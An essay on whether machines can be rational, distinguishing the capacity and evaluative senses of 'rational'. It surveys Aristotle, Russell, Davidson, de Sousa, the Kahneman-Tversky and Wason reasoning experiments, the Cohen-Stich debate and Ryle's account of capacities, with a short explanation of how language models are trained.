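# Can machines be rational or irrational? The capacity for reason, its exercise, and artificial intelligence

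## What is the difference between irrational and non-rational?

Rationality is the quality of thinking and acting on reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of believing or doing something. The philosophers, psychologists and economists who study it use the word "rational" both for a power that human beings have and for the good use of that power. These two senses lie behind an old dispute over whether human beings are rational animals. Bertrand Russell joked that he had never found any evidence that they are, and defenders of the idea, including Antony Flew, answered that only a rational being can be irrational. The two senses also affect what it can mean to call a robot or a chatbot irrational.

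A woman reads in her horoscope that the week favours bold investments. She has kept the column for a year and knows that its predictions came true no more often than guesses would, yet she believes this one and moves her savings. She is irrational, at least about this. A man considering the same investment reads the company's accounts, notices that the person recommending it earns a commission, and decides that the promised returns are probably too good to be true. He is rational. Calling him irrational would be unfair, and he could answer the charge by setting out his reasoning. A stone is neither rational nor irrational, because it believes nothing and does nothing for a reason, so there is nothing in it for evidence to support or undermine. Things like the stone are non-rational, or "arational", as some philosophers write.

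The horoscope reader is therefore more like the careful investor than like the stone. Donald Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason" because of how people explain one another. Suppose someone intends to memorise the Koran because he wants to pass an examination and believes that memorising it will help. We explain his intention by a desire and a belief, and the explanation has the same form whether the belief is sensible or silly. Likewise, the horoscope reader moved her savings because she wanted money and trusted the column. We explain why a stone rolls downhill without mentioning desires or beliefs. Davidson also sees a puzzle in this definition, because if an irrational state is a rational process gone wrong, we have to explain how a process that runs on reasons can go wrong as reasoning.

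Being irrational is also different from being mistaken. The careful investor may turn down a company that later triples in value, but he was still rational to doubt it on the evidence he had. The horoscope reader may get rich and still have chosen irrationally. Brand Blanshard gives the example of a dog that drops its bone for a more inviting one in the water, and infers that dogs must in some sense judge, since only a judgment can be mistaken. He does not infer that the dog is a rational being, and its mistake alone doesn't show whether it is one.

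The horoscope reader falls short of a standard of reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what such standards require. On some accounts, being rational means responding correctly to one's reasons. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to take an umbrella, so a person who sees them and wants to stay dry should take one. On rival accounts, being rational means having beliefs, intentions and actions that fit together. It is then a failure to hold two contradictory beliefs, or to believe that one ought to do something while not intending to do it. The horoscope reader is irrational on the first kind of account because she ignores the column's record. If she also believes, in calmer moments, that the column is worthless as a guide, she is irrational on the second kind too. The stone is non-rational on both, because it has no reasons to respond to and no attitudes that could fit together or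 conflict.

### Two senses of "rational"

"Rational" has two senses, each with its own opposite. In the capacity sense, a being is rational if it has the power to form beliefs and act for reasons, however well or badly it uses that power. The opposite is "non-rational". In the evaluative sense, a being is rational if it uses the power well, on some occasion or in general. The opposite is "irrational". The horoscope reader is rational in the capacity sense but irrational in the evaluative sense.

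| Sense of "rational" | Its opposite | Horoscope reader | Careful investor | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Non-rational | Rational | Rational | Non-rational |
| Evaluative | Irrational | Irrational | Rational | Neither |

Ronald de Sousa (2000) drew this distinction by calling the sense in which all human beings are rational "categorial" and the sense in which only some are, some of the time, "evaluative". He added that it would be more literally correct to call humankind the only irrational animal. In the categorial sense, "rational" contrasts with "arational", so a rational animal is one whose reasoning can sensibly be criticised, and he thinks that human beings are the only ones. De Sousa (2012), in *Why Think?*, gives examples of arational things. A falling stone conforms to the laws of nature without computing its path. A sunflower bends towards the sun because blue light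 makes the cells on the shady side of its stem expand, so bending towards a lamp would not make it irrational.

De Sousa holds that human beings are the only irrational animals, although dogs and wasps also do many odd things. He explains the difference by language. The evidence that a person is irrational usually comes from what they say about their beliefs, desires and intentions. With an animal that cannot speak, an observer has to infer the beliefs and desires from its behaviour, including the behaviour that looks irrational. If the behaviour does not fit the inferred beliefs and desires, the observer may have inferred wrongly.

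De Sousa cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked whether the digger wasp commits the sunk-cost fallacy when it fights for its burrow according to the time it has spent stocking it rather than what the burrow contains. Dawkins concluded that it does not, because every animal optimises something within its constraints and the biologist's task is to find those constraints. De Sousa objects that this is a rule of method rather than a discovery about wasps. He thinks the rule is reasonable, but anyone who follows it has ruled out in advance any finding that an animal without language is irrational. This somewhat weakens his own remark that humans are the only irrational animal, since the remark then rests partly on a policy about how to describe the others. De Sousa himself calls the contrast too neat, and he grants that someone determined to find irrationality in animals could point to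 creatures whose inherited strategies no longer suit a changed environment.

The two senses are not wholly independent. W. V. Quine argued that when a translation makes a foreigner's thought contradictory, the fault is more likely to lie in the translation than in the thought, and Davidson extended the principle to massive error of any kind. De Sousa concludes that treating a being as rational in the categorial sense already involves seeing it, at some level, as rational in the evaluative sense. A person can be irrational about horoscopes and about money, but if every belief we ascribed to her clashed with every other and with everything she did, we would no longer have grounds for ascribing beliefs to her at all.

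*A Brief History of Rationality* gives an admittedly simplified account of how the two senses diverged, set in an invented world called Atwater. Philosophers at the start of the modern age thought of reason as a faculty with a purpose, and they called something reasonable if it agreed with that faculty when it was working properly. Probability theory weakened this connection, because a belief could now count as reasonable on evidence short of proof, whereas the faculty was supposed to deliver certainty. Modern logic, decision theory and early computer science then encouraged theorists to define rationality as conformity to a finite set of rules, without mentioning a faculty. Under such a definition, one can check whether an answer satisfies the rules without asking whether whatever produced it can reason.

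### Open to criticism, or able to reason?

In de Sousa's categorial sense, something is rational if people can aptly judge it more or less irrational. The Aristotelian tradition defines this sense by the capacity for reason. In *The associationist mindset*, Edward Feser (2023) states the traditional view that human beings have this capacity by nature, whether or not they exercise it well, while a dog or a tree "doesn't even rise to the level of irrationality". The first basic capacity he lists is the grasp of abstract concepts, such as the concept of being mortal. In *Aristotelian Rationality*, Alvin Plantinga similarly says that rational creatures have concepts, hold beliefs, and can reason and reflect, even about things far removed in space or time.

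The two definitions usually pick out the same beings, but not always. People call a bus timetable irrational if it has three buses arriving at once and then none for an hour. They are assessing the timetable, but nobody supposes that it can reason, and the criticism belongs to whoever drew it up. Someone going by the word alone might class the timetable as irrational, like the horoscope reader, but it is non-rational, like the stone, because it cannot reason.

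The choice of definition also affects what it means to say that only a rational being can be irrational. On de Sousa's definition, as he says himself, the claim is true by the meaning of the words, so it does not help decide which beings can be assessed as rational or irrational. On the Aristotelian definition, it makes the more substantial claim that a being's reasoning can properly be criticized only if the being has certain powers, and we can investigate whether a given animal or machine has them. The Aristotelian definition is therefore better for questions about machines. People already call software stupid or crazy, but this does not show whether software has a power of reason to misuse.

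Plantinga observes that rational powers come in degrees, that some other animals may have them in rudimentary form, and that creatures elsewhere in the universe may far surpass us. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp line between irrational and non-rational. The distinction also requires an explanation of what it is to have a power that one is not using, or is using badly. Gilbert Ryle's account of capacities is a natural place to start.

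### What Aristotle claimed about human beings

The definition of man as a rational animal is attributed to Aristotle, but Keil and Kreft (2019) point out in *Human Beings as Rational Animals* that it is hard to find in his surviving works. He repeatedly stresses that rationality sets human beings apart, but he never defines the human essence in those terms.

Aristotle wrote about powers and how people use them. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, he considers whether human beings have a function, as carpenters and flute-players do. His answer, which the *Notes on Nicomachean Ethics I.7* quote, is activity of the soul in accordance with reason "or, at least, not without it". Later in the book he describes weak-willed people, whose reason urges them towards what is best while another part of the soul pulls the other way, much as a paralysed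 limb swings left when its owner means to move it right. Aristotle still credits these people with reason, even though they act badly.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* gives a general ground for this. A power that involves reason can produce contrary effects, while a non-rational power can produce only one. Heat can only heat, but a doctor's knowledge can cause disease as well as health. His *Politics* (1999 edition) applies much the same idea to the whole species. Man at his best is the best of animals, but without law and justice he is the worst, because he can use weapons meant for intelligence and virtue for the worst ends. Understood this way, the definition covers foolish and wicked people as well as wise ones, and implies nothing about how often people reason well.

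Aristotle did not, however, attribute the capacity for reason equally to everyone. He held that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow reason in others without having it themselves. He wrote that the slave has no deliberative faculty, that a woman has one "without authority" and that a child's is immature. In the same chapter he also says that slaves, being human, share in reason, which is hard to reconcile with his other claims about them. Feser's version, which ascribes the capacity to human beings by nature, makes no such exception. Aristotle's passages are a reason to be cautious about confidently denying that a being has the capacity. He concedes that one cannot see the beauty of a soul as one sees the beauty of a body, and he gives no way of telling that a particular person lacks the faculty.

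### Agents and two kinds of machine

In the same discussion, Aristotle wrote that if a shuttle could weave by itself, as the tripods of the god Hephaestus moved by themselves, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters no slaves. He thought of such a shuttle as an instrument. Asking whether a machine could be more than that requires two further terms. An agent does things on purpose and for reasons. A person who opens a valve to flood a cellar is an agent, while rain that floods it is not. An agent is accountable if others may properly ask it to justify what it did and blame or sanction it if it cannot.

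A programmed robot is a machine whose makers wrote out its responses in advance as explicit rules. A simple robotic vacuum cleaner might have one rule to reverse ten centimetres and turn right if something presses the front bumper, and another to return to the charger if the battery falls below a fifth. There may be very many rules, and they may combine in ways that surprise the people who wrote them, but an engineer who wants to know why the robot turned right can in principle find the rule responsible.

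A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acquires its behavior differently. Its makers write a program that uses a large amount of text to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than writing the responses themselves. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that did come next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can be used to produce new text. It calculates the probabilities, the software selects a word or fragment and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats.

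Developers usually train the model further by reinforcing the kinds of answer that people rate highly. In mathematics or programming, where software can check a result, they reinforce attempts that end in a correct one. Models trained in this way often write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving an answer. Many can also use tools. The model writes a request to search the web or run a program, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. AI companies call a system that pursues a task through many such steps an "agent". This use of the word is looser than the philosophical one and leaves open whether the system does anything for reasons.

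A language model asked about the horoscope reader's investment will probably advise against it and explain why, although nobody wrote a rule about horoscopes. This verbal explanation is the kind of evidence that de Sousa finds lacking in other animals, but he had in mind speakers whose words express their own beliefs and desires.

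## Does human folly show that humans are not rational animals?

### Russell's joke and the calculating machines

The British logician and philosopher Bertrand Russell opened his wartime essay *Outline of Intellectual Rubbish* (1943) with the words "Man is a rational animal -- so at least I have been told." He wrote that he had looked for evidence of this throughout a long life, in many countries on three continents, but had not yet found any. He had seen great nations follow preachers of "bombastic nonsense" while cruelty, persecution and superstition increased. He took some comfort from history, since folly had always existed and the human race had survived it, and he proposed to compare the silliness of his own day with that of earlier centuries.

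According to Ongley's *Are People Rational?*, the economist John Maynard Keynes complained that Russell's Cambridge friends before the First World War took people to be rational and decent, and missed the "insane and irrational springs of wickedness" in human beings. Russell's views in 1943 were not open to this complaint.

Russell also makes fun of what he thinks was Aristotle's reason for the definition, that some people can do sums. Greek numerals, he explains, were so bad that only very clever people could do complicated calculations. He remarks that calculating machines now do sums better than the cleverest people, yet no one claims that the machines are immortal or divinely inspired. He adds that arithmetic has lost respect as it has become easier. Russell returned to the subject fourteen years later, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, sent him an example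 of a computer program outdoing the logic that Russell had written with Alfred North Whitehead. Russell (1957) replied that he was delighted, and asked how anyone could expect schoolboys to learn sums once they knew that machines did them better.

These two jokes raise different doubts. The first is that people reason badly too often to be called rational animals. The second is that even when people reason well, as in arithmetic, their success may show less than Aristotle supposed, because a machine can match it. Only the first doubt is about folly, and it has a well-known answer.

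### Only a reasoner can reason badly

The answer to Russell is that a being must be able to reason before it can reason badly. This answer is associated with Antony Flew, a British philosopher who defended an Aristotelian view of human beings in *A Rational Animal* (1978). In his review of the book, Brian Davies reports that Flew considers man a rational animal, with equal emphasis on both words, and attributes to him a power of choice, the ability to act or refrain at will. The answer would fit that position well, but it is uncertain whether Flew himself gave it.

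Marianne Talbot, in *Critical Reasoning*, makes the argument using the example of a mug. Suppose someone says that the mug is sitting on the desk doing nothing because it believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to be there more than it wants anything else. We would reject this explanation because the mug is non-rational. If a person sat still because of the same belief and desire, we would think her reasons very strange, but we would accept that she had reasons. As Talbot puts it, "only things that can act for reasons can act for bad reasons."

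Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. To be irrational is to fail in using the power to reason.
2. Only something that has a power can fail in using it.
3. People are often irrational.
4. Therefore, people have the power to reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is plausible for powers in general. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended has blundered, but a cat that knocks the queen over has not, because it was not playing. Russell himself supplies the third premise at length. The superstition and nonsense he complains of are defects of thought, which the weather, for example, cannot have.

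Blindness offers a similar comparison, which goes back to Aristotle. We call a dog blind if it cannot see, but we don't call a stone blind. Aristotle explained that blindness is the absence of sight in something that would naturally have it. In the same way, irrationality is a defect only in the sort of thing that reasons.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because a blind dog lacks the power of sight rather than using it badly. We call it blind because dogs usually can see. If irrationality were like that, the follies that Russell lists would show only that people belong to a kind whose members normally reason, and a particular irrational person might be unable to reason at all. The chess blunder is a better model for the horoscope reader in the previous section, who moved her savings because of a column she knew to be worthless. She can assess a prediction against its record, but on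 this occasion she failed to do so.

Thomas Hobbes had made much the same point three centuries before Russell's essay. In *Leviathan* (1651) he defines reasoning as reckoning with words, by which people add general terms together and draw out the consequences. This lets human beings work out general rules, which other animals cannot do, but it also gives them "the privilege of absurdity", to which only humans are subject, and philosophers most of all. Hobbes distinguishes absurdity from ordinary error, such as seeing clouds and wrongly expecting rain, and he thinks an animal could make a similar error. Absurdity involves putting words together in a way that makes no sense, as in talk of a round quadrangle, so only a creature with words is capable of it.

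Davidson's description of irrationality as a failure within the house of reason belongs to the same line of thought. Hobbes locates the failure in the misuse of language, while Davidson locates it among a person's beliefs, desires and intentions, where one causes another without being a good reason for it. If a man believes he is a fine driver because he wishes he were, his wish causes the belief but does not support it. Both accounts imply that something with no thoughts at all cannot fail in this way.

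Percival (2012) gives a stronger version of the argument in *The Myth of the Closed Mind*. He says that a totally non-rational thing could never make even a mistake, so mistakes are an essential part of being rational. This standard applies to many other animals. A snail can presumably crawl the wrong way, and Percival accepts that slugs and ants are rational to some degree because they allocate scarce resources to their ends. On his usage the argument still works, but it shows only that people are rational in a sense that also applies to slugs. To support the Aristotelian conclusion that people can form beliefs and act for reasons, the argument has to start from failures of reasoning rather than mistakes in general.

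### Does the argument prove that people can reason?

The argument is a good answer to the joke. Russell offered human folly as evidence against the capacity for reason, but one would expect folly from a being that has the capacity and often uses it badly. It is less clear whether the argument also proves that people have the capacity.

A sceptic might deny that a run on a bank is irrational. In her view, the depositors are queuing because other people are queuing, much as starlings turn because the starlings next to them turn. She explains the horoscope reader's behaviour in the same way. The word "bold" in the column set off a habit of moving money, and the reader never weighed the evidence. The sceptic can accept the first two premises, but she denies the third because she thinks the depositors and the horoscope reader never had a power of reason to misuse, which makes their behaviour non-rational.

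We cannot refute her by pointing at the queue, because she does not deny that it exists. To show that the queue is irrational in the sense the first premise defines, we would have to show that the depositors are able to reason, which is the argument's conclusion. The argument is therefore circular as a proof of that capacity, because anyone who accepts the third premise in its full sense has already accepted the conclusion.

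Russell's calculating machines illustrate the problem. A man whose calculator gives him a wrong total may call it stupid, or even irrational. If his calling it irrational were enough to establish the third premise, the argument would show that the calculator has a power of reason. It doesn't show this, because he has given us no grounds for taking "irrational" literally.

The argument does show what someone commits herself to by calling people irrational, so it works against Russell, who did call them that. To answer the sceptic, we need evidence of the capacity that does not come from failures alone. Some comes from what people do after a failure. If a friend shows her the column's record, the horoscope reader may be embarrassed, make excuses, move her savings back, or argue that this month's column has a new author. Starlings do none of these things, and it is hard to describe her responses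 without supposing that she takes the record to count against her belief.

By saying that people are rational, Percival means that they cannot help correcting their errors once they are aware of them. He asks the reader to try to believe sincerely that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody can do this by deciding to, and he concludes that our beliefs depend on how things seem to us rather than on our will. His full claim, which he calls outrageous, is that closed minds are very rare or do not exist. This is hard to reconcile with how long people hold on to refuted opinions. But people can have the capacity for reason without correcting every error they notice, as long as they sometimes change their minds because of the evidence.

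Russell expected his readers to be able to examine their beliefs and give them up. Later in the same essay, he observes that we feel pity rather than anger for someone who maintains that two and two are five or that Iceland is on the equator, and that the most savage disputes concern matters on which there is no good evidence either way. He therefore tells readers who get angry about a difference of opinion to examine their belief, since it probably goes beyond the evidence. He also warns them about opinions that flatter their self-esteem, such as a belief in the superiority of their own sex or nation. This advice would be pointless if readers could not revise their beliefs.

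The sceptic can reply that the embarrassment, the excuses and the change of mind may also be habits, set off by certain words. But if she says this about everyone, she has to say it about herself. She cannot then claim to hold her view because the evidence supports it, or ask us to accept it for that reason. Her view may still be true, even if nobody holds it for a reason, but she cannot argue for it without relying on the capacity for reason that she denies.

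A more moderate sceptic is harder to answer. He grants that people can reason about how to get home or whether a neighbour is lying, but thinks they lack the capacity to reason correctly in some large areas, such as logic and probability. Experiments can test this claim.

### What the reasoning experiments found

Stich's *Is Man a Rational Animal?* describes the main experiments that psychologists have cited as evidence that humans are not rational animals. Many participants did very badly, even though they were ordinary people, often university students, who were neither exhausted nor upset.

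The British psychologist Peter Wason reported the first version of his selection task in 1966. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, and learn that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to check the claim that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The claim is false only if some card combines a vowel with an even number, so they need to turn over E, which might have an even number on the back, and 4, which might have a vowel. Turning over 5 is useless, because the claim allows consonants to go with odd numbers.

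Most people choose E, and many also choose 5, but few choose 4. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four of the early experiments, which had 128 participants in total. Only five people had picked exactly the right two cards, while 59 had picked the pair that corresponds to E and 5. People tended to look for cards that could fit the claim and to overlook one that could refute it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied judgments of probability. In their best-known problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller. Another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist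 movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, for any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

since P(B given A) is at most 1. Yet 89 per cent of participants with no background in statistics ranked the combination above the single statement. So did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral-level students of decision science at Stanford's business school, who had studied probability.

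People make the same error without a description like Linda's, which might seem to trick them into ranking the statements by how well they suit her character. In December 1980, a month after Ronald Reagan's election as president, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people without statistical training to rank the probability of four possible events of the following year. Sixty-eight per cent thought it more probable that Reagan would support unwed mothers and also cut support to local government than that he would support unwed mothers.

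People also neglect base rates, meaning how common something is before one looks at the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a panel had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups then judged from individual descriptions how likely each person was to be an engineer. One description, of a careful man called Jack who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, was meant to suggest an engineer. Another, of a well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession.

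We can work out how far apart the groups' answers should have been using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The odds that Jack is an engineer are the prior odds, those before one reads the description, multiplied by how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. Both groups read the same description, so only the prior odds differed. They were 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 30 in the second, or about 5.4 times as high. If the first group put the probability at 50 per cent, the second should have put it at about 84 per cent, but the two groups gave nearly the same answer. For Dick, whose description was useless, they should have answered 30 and 70 per cent, but the median answer in both groups was 50 per cent.

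When Kahneman and Tversky gave no description, the median answers were correct, at 30 and 70 per cent. People therefore knew how to use the base rate, but even a worthless description led them to ignore it.

This error can matter a great deal in practice. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a thousand people take the test and it detects every real case, one person with the disease and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of those asked came close to this answer, while 45 per cent put the chance at 95 per cent.

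### Are these only performance errors?

A defender of Aristotle can try to explain these results as performance errors, which are failures caused by something other than a lack of the capacity. The idea comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's competence, the internal rules of grammar that the speaker knows but may be unable to state, from the speaker's performance, which also depends on memory, attention and much else. Stich's example is the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." It looks like gibberish, but it can be built in steps. What he wanted cost a certain sum. What that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Putting the first sentence inside the second gives the original, and each step follows the rules of English. Readers know all these rules but reject the result because they cannot keep track of its parts.

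Stich suggests that we could read Aristotle in the same way. People would then have correct internal rules for reasoning, but tiredness, inattention or confusion would often keep them from following those rules. The claim that man is a rational animal would be compatible with any amount of drunken or distracted folly. Many psychologists think it is incompatible with the experiments. Kahneman and Tversky held that people judging probabilities do not follow the theory of probability and rely instead on heuristics, simple methods that often give sensible answers but sometimes lead to severe and systematic error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote that people seem to "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks". On this view, the participants make errors because their competence itself is faulty.

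In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that it cannot. He thought that the standards of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, once those intuitions have been made consistent. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning has to start from the same intuitions, so he concluded that this competence cannot turn out to be faulty. Cohen argued that some of the experiments that seemed to show irrationality had created illusions, like the tricks of perspective that make two equal lines look unequal, while others had tested participants' education. In the remaining cases, he thought, the psychologists had applied the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

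In one of Cohen's examples, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is nineteen times as common. A test that is right in 80 per cent of cases, whichever disease the patient has, indicates B. Out of 100 such patients, 95 have A and 5 have B. The test will indicate B for 19 of the 95 with A and 4 of the 5 with B, so the chance that a patient with this result has B is 4 in 23, or about 17 per cent. Cohen nevertheless thought that the patient should ask for the treatment for B. He argued that the patient wants to know about his own case, and that the frequency of the disease among other people does not bear on that. This is difficult to accept, because 19 of every 23 patients who took his advice would receive the wrong treatment.

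Stich attacks the more general part of the argument. Cohen's account of where standards come from resembles that of the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman held that we justify rules of inference by showing that they agree with the particular inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by the rules. When they conflict, we adjust one or the other until they agree, and philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Stich objects that bad rules could survive this process. In the nineteenth century Henry Coppée published a logic textbook that taught the gambler's fallacy. He wrote that if a face of the dice has failed to come up in very many throws, its chances of coming up grow with every further throw. He had presumably reflected on the matter, and his rule agreed with his judgments. If agreement were all that rationality required, the gambler's fallacy would have been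 rational for Coppée.

Some philosophers accept this consequence. Stich does not claim a decisive argument against them, but points out that, on their view, almost any foolish rule could be rational for someone. In *Could man be an irrational animal?* (1985), he had already argued against attempts to guarantee in advance that humans are rational.

The philosopher Edward Stein gives a different reply in *Without Good Reason* (1996). Even if Cohen is right that our standards come from putting intuitions and principles in order, doing this properly means taking account of probability theory, philosophical argument and psychology as well as untrained intuition. The resulting standards may differ from the rules people had in their heads at the start, so a person's competence can fall short of them. Stein also doubts the analogy with grammar. If all the speakers of a dialect use a double negative,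 it is grammatical in their dialect, and no further fact could show them to be wrong. But if everyone in a town believes that earlier throws of dice affect later ones, they are still wrong, and they will lose money to visitors who know better.

These replies defeat the claim that experiments could never show a faulty competence, but they leave open whether the experiments have shown one. Removing the cause of a performance error should make the error less common, so one can test for such errors by changing the conditions.

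One version of the selection task gives some support to defenders of human reason. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The four cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although none of them solved the version with letters and numbers, which has the same logical form. But they may not have been using a general rule of logic. As Stich reports, some evolutionary psychologists think that the mind contains special mechanisms for social exchange, which help people notice those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. A student with such a mechanism could solve the beer version without grasping the general rule.

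Rewording also reduces errors on the Linda problem. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that our ancestors met probabilities as counts of events, such as 3 out of 20, and that people should do better with counts than with percentages or single cases. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten. Part of the original error may also come from a reasonable guess about what the psychologist means. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. This cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the participants still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active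 in the feminist movement".

Overconfidence has proved harder to correct. Psychologists asked people questions such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, and then asked how sure they were of their answers. When the questions were fairly hard, people who said they were 100 per cent certain were typically right about 80 per cent of the time, and people who said 90 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Warnings made no significant difference, and neither did offers of money or French champagne for accuracy, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Physicians and CIA analysts showed the same pattern.

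Someone who still calls every one of these failures a performance error, whatever the experiment, is protecting the claim of rational competence from evidence. *Thinking about Thinking* (Flew, 1975) describes the same move in a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a crime in Sidcup and says that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads about a worse one in Aberdeen and says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. If no failure could ever count as a failure of competence, we would learn as little about people from the claim that their competence is rational as we learn about Scots from the chauvinist's second statement.

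### How much failure can a capacity survive?

A single failure rarely shows that a capacity is missing. In Philosophy Now's *Narrowing the Divide*, Flew discusses a man who discovers that his arm is paralysed when he tries to move it. The man was wrong on that occasion to think he could move it, but this does not show that he was wrong on the many occasions when the arm was sound. Flew adds that someone who doubts whether he still has a capacity can find out by trying to exercise it. Repeated failure is stronger evidence that a capacity is missing. If a man says he can play the piano but produces only noise on every piano he tries, even when rested and sober, we eventually conclude that he cannot play.

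Stich interprets Aristotle's claim as the claim that people have a correct set of rules for reasoning. The capacity sense of "rational" requires only the power to form beliefs and act for reasons, which a person can have while using some bad rules. Someone who judges that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller does so because the description of Linda suggests a feminist. That consideration would be a good one if the question were which statement suits Linda best. The person has given it the wrong role, but has not done what the mug does. So even if Kahneman and Tversky are right about how people judge probabilities, their results do not show that people are non-rational.

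The pessimists' view also makes it hard to call people's mistakes irrational. If people wholly lacked the rules for judging probabilities, then by the second premise of the argument their mistakes would be no more irrational than the division mistakes of a child who has never learned long division. Those who call the mistakes irrational must think that people could have done better. In the Linda problem they probably could have, since most people can see that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller once someone points it out. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who agreed with Tversky and Kahneman that our minds do not work by the rules of probability, admitted that he knew the right answer to the Linda problem and still felt drawn to the wrong one. In the Harvard test problem, many people need the calculation before they see the answer, so it may be fairer to attribute their mistakes to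 ignorance.

Davidson argued that a person can be irrational about many things but not about everything, because we cannot ascribe beliefs one at a time. To believe that this week favours bold investments, the horoscope reader must also believe many other things, for example that weeks come to an end, that an investment can lose money and that savings belong to someone. So we could not ascribe beliefs to someone whose every belief clashed with the rest. Even an error needs a background of beliefs that mostly fit together, because that background determines what the error is about.

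This argument shows that a sceptic cannot grant people beliefs and desires but deny them any rationality, because having beliefs already involves a fair amount of it. The sceptic could instead deny that people have beliefs. Davidson's argument does not refute that, since it is about what follows if they have them, but very few people are willing to say it. Russell certainly wasn't, because superstition is a kind of belief. Once we grant that people literally hold superstitions, the third premise needs no further support, and the conclusion follows.

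Davidson does not say exactly how much coherence a thinker needs, and perhaps there is no exact amount. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), proposed that someone with beliefs must make some of the sound inferences that those beliefs call for, but need not make all of them. No finite being could make them all, because any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, and most are not worth working out. Cherniak's condition is vague about how many inferences are enough, but the participants in the experiments clearly met it. The 89 per cent who misjudged Linda had read a description, understood eight statements about her and compared each one with the description, and they could not have done any of this without a power to reason.

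## What is a capacity, and how does it differ from a habit?

Someone who misjudges Linda has a power to reason and uses it badly. This description depends on distinguishing a power from its use. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a detailed account of the difference in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that the mind is a second thing hidden inside the body, which he called "the ghost in the machine". He thought people believe in the ghost partly because they take words such as "know" and "clever" to report hidden events. In his view, these words mostly describe what a person is able or likely to do.

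### Capacities and tendencies

"He is smoking a cigarette" reports an occurrence, something going on now. "He is a smoker" can be true while the man is asleep, because it ascribes a disposition to him, which means roughly that he would do certain things under certain conditions. Glass is brittle even if nothing ever hits it, because it would shatter if something did. Ryle compares a statement about a disposition to a season ticket. If we know that John Doe knows French and hear that he has read a telegram in French, we can infer that he understood it, and we can keep making such inferences as long as he knows the language.

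Tendencies and capacities are both dispositions, but a tendency to do something implies the capacity to do it, and not the reverse. A dog that tends to howl at the moon must be able to howl, but it could have that ability and hardly ever use it. The folly that Russell complained of is evidence of what people tend to do, but it doesn't settle what they can do.

A person can also fail many times and still have a capacity. Ryle says we would not stop saying that a man knows French because he failed to respond to it when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or because he could not translate a highly technical treatise. We expect him to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks. "Knows French" is vague, but Ryle thinks the phrase is no less useful for that.

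Anyone who can calculate can also miscalculate. Ryle points out that "can" has different meanings in the two halves of that sentence. Calculating is a competence. A person who has it may also miscalculate, but that is a liability rather than a further skill.

### Why one performance settles so little

Some dispositions show themselves in only one way, as brittleness does when glass shatters and a smoking habit does when a smoker smokes. Others can be exercised in indefinitely many ways. Ryle's example is the heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*. To show what kind of pride it was, Jane Austen had to describe the heroine's actions, words and feelings in a great many situations, because no single reaction amounted to it.

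Beliefs are like this too. A skater may insist that the ice will bear his weight, but if he stays near the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts, he has his doubts. We judge what he believes from what he says and does together.

People exercise the capacity for reason in many ways, such as working out a bill, doubting a flattering offer and noticing that two witnesses cannot both be right. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore poor evidence of whether someone has the capacity. Ryle describes a drunk man at a chessboard who makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would not admire the same move in another player, and he cannot say what threat he was under.

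### Habits and intelligent capacities

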